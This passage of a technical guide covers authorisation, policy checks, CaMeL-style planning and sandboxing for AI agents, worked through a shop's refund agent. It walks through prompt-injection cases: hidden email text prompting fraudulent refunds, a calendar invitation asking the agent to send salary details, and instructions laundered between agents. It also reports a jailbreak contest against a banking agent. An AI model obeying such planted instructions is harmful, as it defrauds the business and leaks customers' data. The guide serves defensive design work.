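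This works only if the model doesn't choose the order in the token. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could gain access to twenty orders by requesting twenty tokens. The case system should therefore use ordinary code to match the email to an order, and the authorisation server should take the order number from the case. If a customer writes about three orders, the shop can issue three tokens or send the case to an employee, but the model must not make that decision.

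Many support emails arrive when no employee is involved. The customer hasn't logged in, and a sender's address can be forged, so the token shouldn't name her as the subject. Instead, the agent can use OAuth to obtain a token in its own name, with itself as the subject. The token still contains the case and order, and the owner listed in the registry is responsible for the agent's work. Inventing a "system user" as the subject would make the records harder to interpret.

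### When one agent hands work to another

The support agent may need to know whether the lamp broke in transit, and ask a second agent that reads the courier's records. The consultancy Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several parties within a single task and pass derived permissions to other agents. For the lamp, the permissions should narrow like this:

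| Party | Authority in this case |
|---|---|
| Employee | View all orders and refund up to €500 |
| Support agent | View order 48213 and refund up to €60 |
| Parcel agent | Read the delivery record of order 48213 |

The parcel agent reads text from couriers and customers, so an attacker could hijack it as well. If it can only read one delivery record, the attacker gains little.

Delegation has to narrow authority even when the agent receiving the request has more permissions than the one sending it. Suppose a finance agent may pay suppliers up to €5,000, and a hijacked support agent asks it for a payment. If the finance agent acts on its own permissions, the confused deputy problem recurs, and the attacker gains access to €5,000 through an agent that could refund only €60. The authorisation server should grant only what both the incoming token and the finance agent's own permissions allow.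 The finance agent would then get no permission to pay a supplier for this request, because the support agent had no such permission to delegate.

Token exchange can handle the handover in two stages. The support agent first exchanges its token for one addressed to the parcel agent, with permission only to read the delivery record. The parcel agent then presents this token with its own credential and receives one addressed to the courier database. In the final token, the employee is still the subject and the parcel agent is the actor, with the support agent listed inside the actor field as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, a service bases its decision on the current actor and treats earlier ones as history.

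Passing the original token on unchanged is easier, but it gives the parcel agent the power to refund €60, which it doesn't need. The courier database records the support agent as the requester instead of the parcel agent. The database also has to ignore the audience field to accept the token, because the token is addressed to the refund service. It would then accept tokens meant for any other service in the company. Suspending the parcel agent wouldn't end its access, because the token doesn't name it.

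A technique called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) can block this kind of reuse. The authorisation server binds the token to a private key, and the program signs each request with that key. A program without the key can't use the token. NIST recommends DPoP and similar methods against token theft. They don't help against a hijacked agent, which still has its own key.

RFC 8693 defines the format of a token exchange but leaves the rules to the server, so a carelessly configured server could issue a token with more authority than the one it received. Macaroons, a stricter token design that Google researchers published in 2014, let any holder add a restriction without contacting the issuer, but nobody can remove a restriction that an earlier holder added. Few commercial services accept macaroons. Transaction Tokens, a standard still in development, would carry information about the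 original request through a whole chain of calls, to help ensure that authority shrinks with each delegation.

None of these formats can show that an agent's work still serves its original purpose. As a reader commented under NIST's August post, an agent can switch tools, data sources or helpers until the work has drifted from what the person wanted, even though every authorisation along the way was valid.

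### How MCP servers authorise clients

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for this. Booth and colleagues call OAuth its primary method for authorising agents' access and note that the MCP specification follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, which consolidates the older standard and removes some unsafe options. In OAuth's terms, the MCP server is the protected resource, the MCP client inside the agent's program requests access, and a separate authorisation server issues the tokens. Under the November 2025 revision of the specification, connecting to a remote order server works roughly as follows:

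1. The client sends a request without a token. The order server refuses it and points the client to a file that lists the authorisation servers it trusts.
2. The client identifies itself to one of those servers. The shop may have registered the client in advance. Otherwise the client can supply the address of a public document that describes it, or register automatically if the server allows that.
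3. The employee logs in through a browser and approves the access. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. A check called PKCE prevents another program from using an intercepted code.
4. In its requests, the client specifies the order server as the intended audience. The authorisation server should issue a token that is valid only there.
5. The client sends the token with every call. The order server must verify it each time and reject tokens issued for other services.
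6. If a call needs a permission that the token lacks, the order server returns an error listing the missing scope, and the client can ask for further approval.

An MCP server must not forward the client's token to another service. If the order server needs data from the courier, it must get a separate token for the courier's system. This rule addresses the same problem that arises when agents pass tokens to each other unchanged. In both cases, developers are tempted to forward the token because it takes one line of code.

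Authorisation is optional in MCP, so an operator can run a server that accepts calls from anyone who can reach it. The authorisation procedure also applies only to servers that communicate over HTTP. A local server that the agent's program starts on the same machine normally takes its credentials from its environment, often as a static key. Support for MCP therefore doesn't imply any access control, and companies should check how each server is configured.

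The browser step doesn't suit an agent that answers emails overnight with no user present. Optional extensions let a program obtain a token in its own name, or let a company's login system decide centrally which MCP servers an employee's agent may use. The second arrangement relies on the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which NIST lists as an emerging standard.

MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server request more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to collect passwords, which an agent could then use to impersonate the user. The MCP specification also warns against requesting sensitive information this way. An employee should therefore treat a password request in the agent's window as suspicious, even if the agent is genuine.

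### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

Some services, including older payment systems, accept only a static API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has it. NIST notes that such keys don't prove identity, usually give broad access, and often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent adds another way for keys to leak, because a prompt injection can make the model read one of these files and include the key in a reply.

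A credential broker removes the key from the agent's reach. It is a separate program outside the sandbox, often part of the gateway. For a refund, it works like this:

1. The support program sends the refund request to the broker with its workload identity and task token, but without the payment key.
2. The broker verifies both and asks the decision point whether to allow the refund.
3. If the answer is yes, the broker takes the key from a secure store, adds it to the request and sends the request to the payment service.
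4. The broker removes any secrets from the response and passes the rest to the support program.

Project Navi, a small company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposed a variant for software-development agents with three containers: an untrusted one for the agent, a hardened one for the broker, and a privileged one that runs approved actions. Its design also includes "capability leases" and a procedure for obtaining informed human consent. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026), a product directory, lists 16 identity and authorisation tools for agents, two of them with open-source editions. One of the 16, Aembit, keeps credentials for other services out of the agent. Since October 2026, it can also give an employee's personal agent its own identity, which the company can revoke separately. The directory's entries are based on vendors' sites and other public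 sources, and its lab result for Aembit was still pending in November.

| | Static API key in the agent | Short-lived token in the agent | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can copy | A key that works until someone replaces it | A token that works for minutes, or not at all without its private key | No key for the outside service |
| How narrow access can be | Usually the whole service | One service, task or order | As narrow as the broker's rules, even for a service with only broad keys |
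| What a hijacked agent can do | Anything the key allows | Anything the token allows | Anything the broker allows |
| How to cut off access | Replace the key everywhere | Stop issuing tokens and wait, or have services check for revocation | Block the agent at the broker |
| Main cost | Little work at first, and a difficult clean-up after a leak | An authorisation server and services that support it | Another system to protect and keep running |

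A broker prevents the theft of a key but not its misuse. A hijacked support agent can still ask the broker for refunds, and the broker attaches the real payment key to every request it allows. The broker also has to restrict each key to a set destination. If the agent could choose the address, it could send a refund request to an attacker's server, and the broker would deliver the key there. Even a legitimate service can leak a key if one of its test pages returns the full request to the sender.

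The broker becomes an attractive target because it holds or can fetch the keys for many agents. The shop should use short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them and keep the broker for the rest. The two also work well together when the broker obtains a fresh token for each task and attaches it outside the sandbox. A static key in the agent's own environment is acceptable for a trial with invented data, but such trials tend to become production systems.

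### NIST's project and the gaps in current standards

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, is planning a demonstration of agent identity. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues started the work and was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Its questions cover how agents should authenticate, how an organisation can establish least privilege when it can't predict an agent's actions, and how to link an agent's actions to human approval. The initial project covers agents inside organisations but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it would exclude a customer's shopping agent that writes to the support address.

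The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk summary (Galluzzo, 2026). Discussing the NIST work, the password-management company 1Password called for authorisation and authentication that adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes. In comments that seem to answer a separate NIST request on agent security, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) identified a more basic difficulty, which is that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" for super intelligence, offers a summary of the responses and accepts further comments on a rolling basis.

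In August, NIST used the responses to describe five poor practices: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. It promised to publish "identity and authorization principles necessary for durable agentic design". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three colleagues, appeared on 27 October as the second post in the series.

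Standards already meet many of the needs that NIST identified before the tenets appeared, though some of them only within a single organisation:

| Need | Relevant standards | How far they meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | SPIFFE, OAuth | Met within one organisation; WIMSE, for identities across several systems, is still emerging |
| Short-lived tokens for a single service | OAuth, JSON Web Tokens | Met |
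| Protection against stolen tokens | DPoP | Met where the issuer and the service both support it |
| Permission for a particular order and amount | Rich Authorization Requests | Partly met; each service must define and enforce its own fields |
| Less authority at each handover | Token exchange, Transaction Tokens | Partly met; today it depends on the issuer's rules |
| Identities for consumers' own agents | Work by the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body | Unmet; the work is at an early stage |
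| Evidence that a request matches what the person wanted | None | Unmet; Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey intent |

A shop that builds its own support agent can therefore use existing technology to avoid shared passwords and permanent keys. Better tokens won't solve the problem in the last row, because a hijacked agent could state a false intention as easily as it makes a false request.

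NIST also worked with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on guidance about tokens in general. The draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (2025), was for federal agencies and cloud providers. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, the draft warned that weaknesses in how organisations protect, validate and revoke tokens pose a serious risk to federal systems and cloud services. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September.

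The consultancy KPMG picked out several steps in the draft that organisations could take early: reviewing how their services validate tokens, listing the keys that sign tokens, checking audience restrictions, and settling which duties belong to the cloud provider. KPMG also expected separate guidance for AI agents to be published later. The signing keys deserve particular attention because an attacker with the authorisation server's key could create a valid token for any agent, employee and amount that would pass every check in the refund service.

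### Common failures and their signs

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes an invented but plausible purchasing agent. To save time, its developers reuse a service account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and changed supplier bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, its credentials are long-lived, and investigators have to reconstruct what happened from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

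Shared accounts like this one are easy to recognise. The same account name appears on several machines at once, and nobody dares to change the password because they don't know what would stop working. Operators can fix this by giving each agent its own identity and removing permissions from the old account one at a time, while watching for failed calls.

Inherited user rights are harder to notice because the agent's actions appear under the user's name. An agent on an employee's laptop runs under her account and can open whatever she can, including salary files that have nothing to do with its task. Signs of this include activity under her name while she is on holiday and hundreds of files opened in a minute. The company should give the agent a separate account or a sandbox, and use tokens that list the agent as the actor.

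An orphaned agent keeps running after its owner or purpose has gone. Its registry entry may name someone who has left the company, or its credentials may keep renewing although it hasn't handled a case for months. Short-lived credentials don't solve this by themselves, since the issuer will keep replacing them for years. Renewal should require a current owner and a review date that hasn't passed. Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across several systems. A company could use it to delete the agent's accounts when the owner leaves.

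A service that accepts tokens meant for another service usually shows no errors, because the calls succeed. Logs may reveal a token for the order service in a successful request to the refund service, but only if they record the token's audience field. A more reliable check is to send the refund service a genuine, unexpired token for the order service in a test environment, with an otherwise correct request. The refund service should reject it. If it issues the refund, any program that can read an order may also be able to issue refunds.

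## Deciding each action before it runs

A token can limit the support agent to refunding up to €60 on one order, but software outside the model still has to decide whether a particular refund should go ahead. A limit in the agent's instructions is only text in the model's input, and a customer's email could override it.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which contestants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, the policy outside the model allowed almost everything, so the model was the main obstacle and the results give an idea of how much protection it offers by itself. It declined to request the transfer in about a quarter of 788 attempts. Nearly all the others succeeded, which put the contestants' success rate at 74.6%.

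An outside check receives the tool's name and inputs as structured data and looks up the relevant facts itself. A persuasive email can change which refund the model requests, but it can't change the price in the order database. This protection disappears if the facts come from the agent. For example, if the policy requires a verified customer and the agent can write "customer verified" in the case file, the model's output determines whether that requirement is met.

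### Four places to enforce a decision

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) compares six enforcement points in four broad locations. It finds a recurring trade-off in which checks close to the model have more information about the task but less power to block an action than checks close to the resource.

| Location | What it can check | What it misses | How a call can avoid it |
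|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, the program around the model | The task, earlier steps and the proposed call | The current state of the order, unless it looks this up | Another program, or code written by the agent, calls the tool |
| Tool gateway | The tool, its inputs, the token and calls from other agents | The text that prompted the call, unless the framework passes this on | The agent connects to the tool directly |
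| The tool or API itself | The real order or account, for every caller | The task and often the person behind it, since it may receive only a credential | An attacker has to compromise the service |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections | The meaning of a request, so refunds of €60 and €6,000 look alike | The agent uses a permitted program or connection |

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the differences with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, but one invitation contains a line telling it to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. A gateway in front of the mail service finds a valid token and an external recipient. Without more information, it must either block all external mail or let this message through. The framework can block this message alone if it has recorded that the request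 came from the invitation. But if a second agent sends the email by another route, the framework never receives the call, and only the mail service can refuse it.

The shop should therefore enforce the refund policy at the gateway and repeat the simplest limits in the refund service. If it can't add rules to an outside payment provider's service, it can keep the only payment key at the gateway so that every payment request has to go through it. The framework can supply the case history, and operating-system restrictions can keep the agent's code from opening other connections.

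Uchibeke's own design, the Open Agent Passport, runs its check from a hook in the agent framework. The framework must wait for an answer before it calls a tool. The hook is easy to add to existing agents, but the check depends on the framework calling the hook every time. An attacker who controls the framework can skip the check.

### A policy for the refund tool

A deny-by-default policy lists the conditions for allowing an action and refuses everything else. The shop's policy could look like this, with all amounts in euros:

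```text
decide(request):
    case  = case_system.find(request.token.case)
    order = order_database.find(request.order)

    if request.agent == "support-agent"
       and request.tool == "create refund"
       and request.amount > 0
       and order.customer == case.customer
       and order.refunded + request.amount <= order.paid
       and order.refunded + request.amount <= 100
       and refunds_today + request.amount <= 2000
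    then
       add request.amount to order.refunded and refunds_today
       return ALLOW

    return DENY, with the condition that failed

if a lookup fails or a value is missing: return DENY
```

The customer in the case comes from the case system, which the model can't edit. Counting earlier refunds on the order prevents split payments. The amount must also be positive, because a refund of minus €500 would lower the daily total and allow more payments.

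Three requests on the same day would produce these results:

| Request | Facts from the shop's systems | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €60 for order 48213, a broken lamp | The order belongs to the customer in the case. She paid €60 and has had no refund. Today's refunds total €1,240. | Allow. The new daily total is €1,300. |
| €95 for order 47750, requested after the agent read hidden text in an email | The order belongs to a different customer. | Deny, because the customers don't match. |
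| €80 for order 48377, a broken kettle | The order belongs to the customer, who paid €80. Today's refunds total €1,950. | Deny, because the total would reach €2,030. |

The kettle's owner has done nothing wrong, so the gateway should send her request to the approval queue. It should do the same for a refund above €100. A mismatch between customer and order is more likely to come from an attack or a software fault, so someone should investigate it instead of simply approving the payment.

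The policy has to check and update the totals in a single step. Otherwise, two gateways could both read a daily total of €1,940, each allow a €50 refund, and bring the total to €2,040. If a payment fails, the system must subtract its amount from the totals.

These rules alone would allow the twenty fraudulent €95 refunds to one customer, since the orders are all hers and the total can fit within the daily limit. The single-order token stops them, and the shop could add a limit per customer. Neither measure can verify whether the lamp was broken.

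In production, the shop would write the rules in a policy language. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, uses statements that permit or forbid an action. It allows a request only if at least one permit statement matches and no forbid statement does. Open Policy Agent is an open-source decision engine with its own language, Rego, for writing rules about many kinds of system. With either, the gateway must supply facts such as the day's refund total, which another component must keep up to date.

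### When every call is permitted

An agent can cause harm through a sequence of calls that are each permitted. Suppose an order record contains both the delivery date and a private note from staff who suspect the customer of fraud. The customer's email contains a hidden instruction to paste the whole record into the reply. The agent is allowed to look up the order and to write to the customer, but together these two actions disclose the note.

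A running total solves this kind of problem for money, but a comparable limit for information is much harder to write. Surapani and colleagues assessed ten families of security mechanisms, including OAuth, sandboxes and capability systems, and found that none could fully limit how much information an agent combines over a task. The first version of the Open Agent Passport evaluates each call independently, so it would miss many small transfers that together exceed a limit. A draft of the next version adds totals over a period.

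Information-flow control handles the private note by tracking data between calls. Computer scientists developed its foundations in the 1970s. For the support agent, it would work as follows:

1. When a value enters the system, the software labels it with its source and permitted readers. The customer and staff may read the delivery date, but only staff may read the fraud note.
2. When the software combines values, it combines their labels. A draft reply that contains both the date and the note has only staff as permitted readers.
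3. Before a tool call, a policy compares the labels with the call's effect. The customer isn't a permitted reader of this draft, so the software refuses to send it.

Labels can also protect against false instructions. For example, the shop may refuse any payment whose recipient comes from an email. But a language model mixes everything it reads. If one model reads the email, the order and the note, cautious software has to treat every later word as influenced by all three, and would then block almost every useful reply.

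### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids the mixing by using two language models. A privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, connects them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the procedure, which would look like this for the support agent:

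1. The privileged model receives a trusted request and descriptions of the tools. A stranger's email can't serve as the trusted request, so the shop has to supply one, such as "Handle the damage complaint in this case."
2. The model writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python.
3. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the privileged model can't read.
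4. When the plan needs information from free text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format.
5. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the labels on to anything computed from it.
6. Before each tool call, a policy examines the inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

A simplified plan might be:

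```text
email = read_email(case)
fault = quarantined_model("Which item is damaged?", email)
order = look_up_order(case.order)
price = find_price(order, fault.item)
refund(case.order, price)
reply(case.customer, "We have refunded " + price)
```

Hidden text in the email might make the quarantined model return the wrong item, but it can't add nineteen more refunds, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading the email and included only one refund.

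The policies in the last step are tricky to write. The price comes from the order database, but the program used the email to choose which price to look up, so the label lists both sources. A rule against payments that depend on an email would block every refund in this plan. A workable rule would allow the program to use the email to select an item but require the amount to match the database.

### CaMeL's protection and its cost

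Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, divided the benchmark's tools among several cooperating agents and ran it with five models (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Garby, Gordon and Sands, who developed a competing design, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026).

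| Measurement | Without CaMeL | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of five models (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% | 0.2% | Not tested |
| Banking tasks completed with GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | Not tested | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Banking tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 (Garby and colleagues) | Not tested | 70.8% | 37.5% |

Most of the protection in these tests comes from fixing the plan in advance. Even with the policies off, only five attacks succeeded in the 622 completed runs that Garby and colleagues counted for security. Turning the policies on reduced that to none in 588 runs but cut completed tasks by nearly half. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the suite has only 16 tasks, each run three times.

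The 12.9% average also combines very different results across models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Newer models resist the benchmark's attacks well, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to a model may succeed more often. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

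CaMeL lowers the success rate even without its policies. On a separate set of 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, the drop averaged 21.6 percentage points, and 13.4 for the two strongest models. Many failures occurred because the plan couldn't change after the agent had seen the data. If a customer writes that the lamp is broken and the kettle never arrived, a plan for damaged goods has no step for the missing kettle.

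The second model also adds delay, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) puts at more than 10 seconds when the quarantined model has to process ten emails. Reusing approved plans and reading structured data with ordinary code cut delay and token use by up to half in internal tests. A support department could benefit from both measures because it handles the same few kinds of complaint every day.

### What has followed CaMeL

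CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted a request for a copy, and the request ends up in the summary. The coordinator's plan inserts the summary into its instructions to a third agent. That agent's privileged model treats the whole message as trusted and adds an email to the attacker's address.

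The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it in the benchmark. It reduced the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. The shop would need the same separation when its support agent asks the parcel agent about a delivery.

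CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so a task may run for several minutes before the interpreter refuses the final step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states, then uses a program called a model checker to search for a path that breaks a rule. Rules can cover order and completion, such as "confirm the order before paying" or "every case must end with a reply or a transfer to staff". If the check fails, the planning model receives the path that broke the rule and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans, and CaMeL still checks actual amounts as the plan runs.

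Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's labels. CaMeL labels a variable when the program changes it, but the absence of a change can also reveal a secret. Suppose a program changes a public value if an account balance is low and otherwise leaves it alone. If the value stays the same, an observer learns that the balance is not low, although the value has no secret label. CaMeL's retry mechanism creates another leak, since an attacker can learn a little from whether each attempt fails.

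Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language whose interpreter tracks these indirect influences. Garby and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that changing secret inputs doesn't affect what an outside observer can learn, except possibly through whether the program finishes. A program can mark an untrusted value as acceptable, which makes the exception visible to a reviewer. Their test agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

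In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one when the user has told the agent to pay whatever bill the file contains. They also can't show whether a customer is lying about a broken lamp.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

The refund policy produces the same result every time, but it doesn't allow a sensible exception for the owner of the kettle. A language model could take into account her long history as a customer or detect that an email resembles a known fraud, but it would have to process text that an attacker may have written. The security of the decision would then depend on the same kind of judgement that made the agent vulnerable.

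Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, put language models inside the policy decision point. A coordinating agent first consults up to three specialists, on identity, certificates and threats. Any of them can refuse the request outright. If none does, the coordinator turns to supporting specialists in areas such as device security, access policy and activity logs. Each specialist *i* gives the request a trust score *s* and states its confidence *c*, both between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines them:

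T = Σ(cᵢ × sᵢ) / Σcᵢ

The system allows the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.85 for a classified zone. One core specialist can therefore block access but can't grant it alone. All the specialists in the prototype use the same language model, which weakens the separation between them because a text that misleads one could mislead the rest.

Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 invented requests in a simulated military network. The system was supposed to refuse half of the requests. They also turned the same policies into ordinary rules.

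| | Agentic-ZTA | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Wrongly allowed | 3 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Wrongly refused | 5 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Time for one decision | About 46 to 134 seconds | Less than a millisecond |

The prototype ran without a graphics processor, so better hardware should make it much faster, but accuracy is a more basic problem. Roy and colleagues argue that models can adapt to new threats and explain their decisions. Fixed rules already covered every request in the test, so the results show the drawbacks of using models without testing the main reason for using them. The researchers also didn't test prompt injection, which matters most when the requester is an AI agent that reads strangers' emails.

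Uchibeke argues the opposite. The Open Agent Passport checks each call against a signed list of the agent's permissions and limits, without using a language model. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding the client's network delay. None of the 879 attempts at the contest's hardest level succeeded.

That last result came from the hardest level, which gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0. It shows that contestants couldn't talk their way past a policy that blocked every transfer, but it is weak evidence that a policy could allow legitimate payments while stopping fraudulent ones. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the system.

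Fixed rules can also produce errors, as they did in Raghav and colleagues' policy kernel. But an engineer can reproduce such an error and correct the rule, while correcting a model's instructions may change its other decisions.

Fixed rules should set the outer limits for an agent that handles money. Surapani and colleagues also argue that a risk score must not replace firm prohibitions, but may decide whether a permitted action needs further approval. The shop could let a model hold a suspicious €60 refund for an employee to review, but never let it approve a refund that breaks the rules. An attacker who deceives the model can then avoid that review but can't exceed the limits. The model could still delay honest customers' refunds by mistake, so the shop should count those delays too.

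### Access that an agent gains while working

The refund policy depends on the shop knowing in advance what each tool can do. But some tools return things that give the agent new powers, such as a password, a rented server or another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated server with read-only access. The order and payment are correct, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential and a connection to outside networks, which a check on the purchase would miss.

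Their design treats the purchase and the use of the result as separate decisions:

1. The agent proposes to acquire something, and the system authorises the attempt.
2. The system reserves the money or other resources it needs.
3. It sends the order to the provider.
4. It places whatever comes back in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. It determines the new resource's actual powers from authenticated information supplied by the provider.
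6. It activates the resource only if those powers, together with everything the agent already has, remain within the task's limits.

The agent receives a reference to the resource, while a broker keeps the actual credential and checks each later use. A policy might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the web, but not both, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Zhu and Wang also cover free resources, since an agent could open four free accounts under different names without spending anything. A refund doesn't cancel a credential, so a refunded credential must still count toward the agent's limit.

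In their tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a trial with software containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorised container. The researchers, whose affiliations include the company Accentrust, designed these cases themselves. Their safety proofs also assume that every new resource passes through the broker and that its provider supplies reliable information about what the resource can do. If that information is missing, the system keeps the resource in quarantine.

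The support agent doesn't need most of this design because it has no reason to rent servers or open accounts. Its policy should refuse such requests. The design better suits a software-development agent that sets up test systems.

### When a person should decide

Human approval is useful for actions that are hard to reverse, unusually large or dependent on facts the software can't check. Surapani and colleagues recommend renewed approval for high-consequence actions, including external messages, payments, deletions and changes to permissions. Applied literally, this would require an employee to approve every refund and reply, but the shop can reasonably exempt refunds within its limits and replies to the original sender because it has already restricted the damage they can do.

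An employee also shouldn't be able to approve everything. If an order belongs to a different customer, her approval shouldn't override the mismatch. If the case system is wrong, she should correct the case and let the gateway evaluate a new request.

A question such as "Allow this action?" gives her too little information. Surapani and colleagues want the approver to see the operation, its inputs, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced it and the authority the agent is using. For a €130 refund, the screen could contain:

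| Information | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Refund €130 for order 48302 to the original card | The call held at the gateway |
| Reason for review | The amount exceeds the agent's €100 limit | The decision point |
| Order | One coffee machine, €130, delivered on Tuesday | The order database |
| Influence on the request | The customer's email and one photograph | The framework's record of what the agent read |
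| Earlier refunds | None on this order, two for this customer this year | The payment system |
| Choices | Approve once, reduce the amount, refuse, ask the customer | The approval system |

The agent's summary can appear below these facts, labeled as the agent's work. The screen should display the email as plain text, including any text the sender tried to hide. If the employee reduces the amount, the gateway has to evaluate the changed request again.

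Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop examining them. Suppose the shop requires approval for each of its 300 daily refunds. At one minute per request, reviewing them takes five hours. If only one request in 300 is fraudulent, the employee can approve everything without looking and be right 299 times. An attacker can make this worse by sending a series of harmless requests before a harmful one.

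People cite approval fatigue with AI agents more confidently than the evidence supports. Surapani and colleagues argue that too many confirmations lead people to approve requests mechanically, but they don't measure the effect, and they call the right number of prompts an open research question. NIST also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, but neither source establishes how many requests a person can review before their attention declines.

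The shop can find its own limit by recording how long each review takes and occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the employee should refuse. If she approves the tests within seconds, adding more prompts won't help. The shop should use fixed rules for routine cases, or lower the agent's limits until fewer decisions need her attention.

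## Isolating the agent and its network connections

A refund policy at the tool gateway controls only the requests that reach the gateway. Suppose a customer sends the shop a PDF that exploits a flaw in the software that opens attachments. The attacker can then run code where the support agent runs, and that code can bypass the gateway. It can search the disk for passwords, scan the company network or send order records to an outside server. Isolation limits what such code can reach, whether it came from an attacker or the agent wrote it while trying to finish a task.

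*Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, a guide by NVIDIA's security teams, separates controls that influence what an agent tries, such as instructions and model training, from controls that determine what it can do, such as a sandbox. The sandbox has to exist before the agent starts, and everything the model directs must run inside it, including plugins and local MCP servers. If the sandbox is only a tool that the agent may call, the agent can run its code outside it.

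Isolation doesn't judge permitted requests, however. A hijacked agent in a perfect sandbox can still ask the gateway for a €95 refund.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

Programs reach files, networks and other programs by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker who finds a flaw in a kernel that several sandboxes share may be able to take over the machine and every sandbox on it. Types of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

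Process restrictions are the lightest type of isolation. On Linux, Landlock limits which files a program can open, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. The program still runs directly on the host's kernel. A container adds a separate view of files, processes and network connections, as well as limits on memory and processor time. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* notes that a container still shares the host's kernel, which is a potential weakness.

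gVisor, an open-source system from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, so an attacker usually has to break it before he can attack the real one. Small virtual machines go further. Each has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate it from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed for this purpose, leaves out most of the simulated hardware of a normal virtual machine and thus offers less to attack. Kata Containers lets administrators manage small virtual machines with the tools they already use for containers.

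| Type | What it shares with the host | Start-up time | Overhead while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files or services the rules permit | Almost nothing extra | Very small |
| Container | The kernel | Usually under a second if its files are already on the machine | Small |
| gVisor | A reduced set of the kernel's functions | Close to a container's | Small for calculations, but high for programs that open many files or connections |
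| Firecracker | The processor and the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines | At most 125 milliseconds for a minimal machine, according to its developers' specification, plus the time to load the agent's software | About 5 MiB of memory for Firecracker itself, plus a separate operating system |

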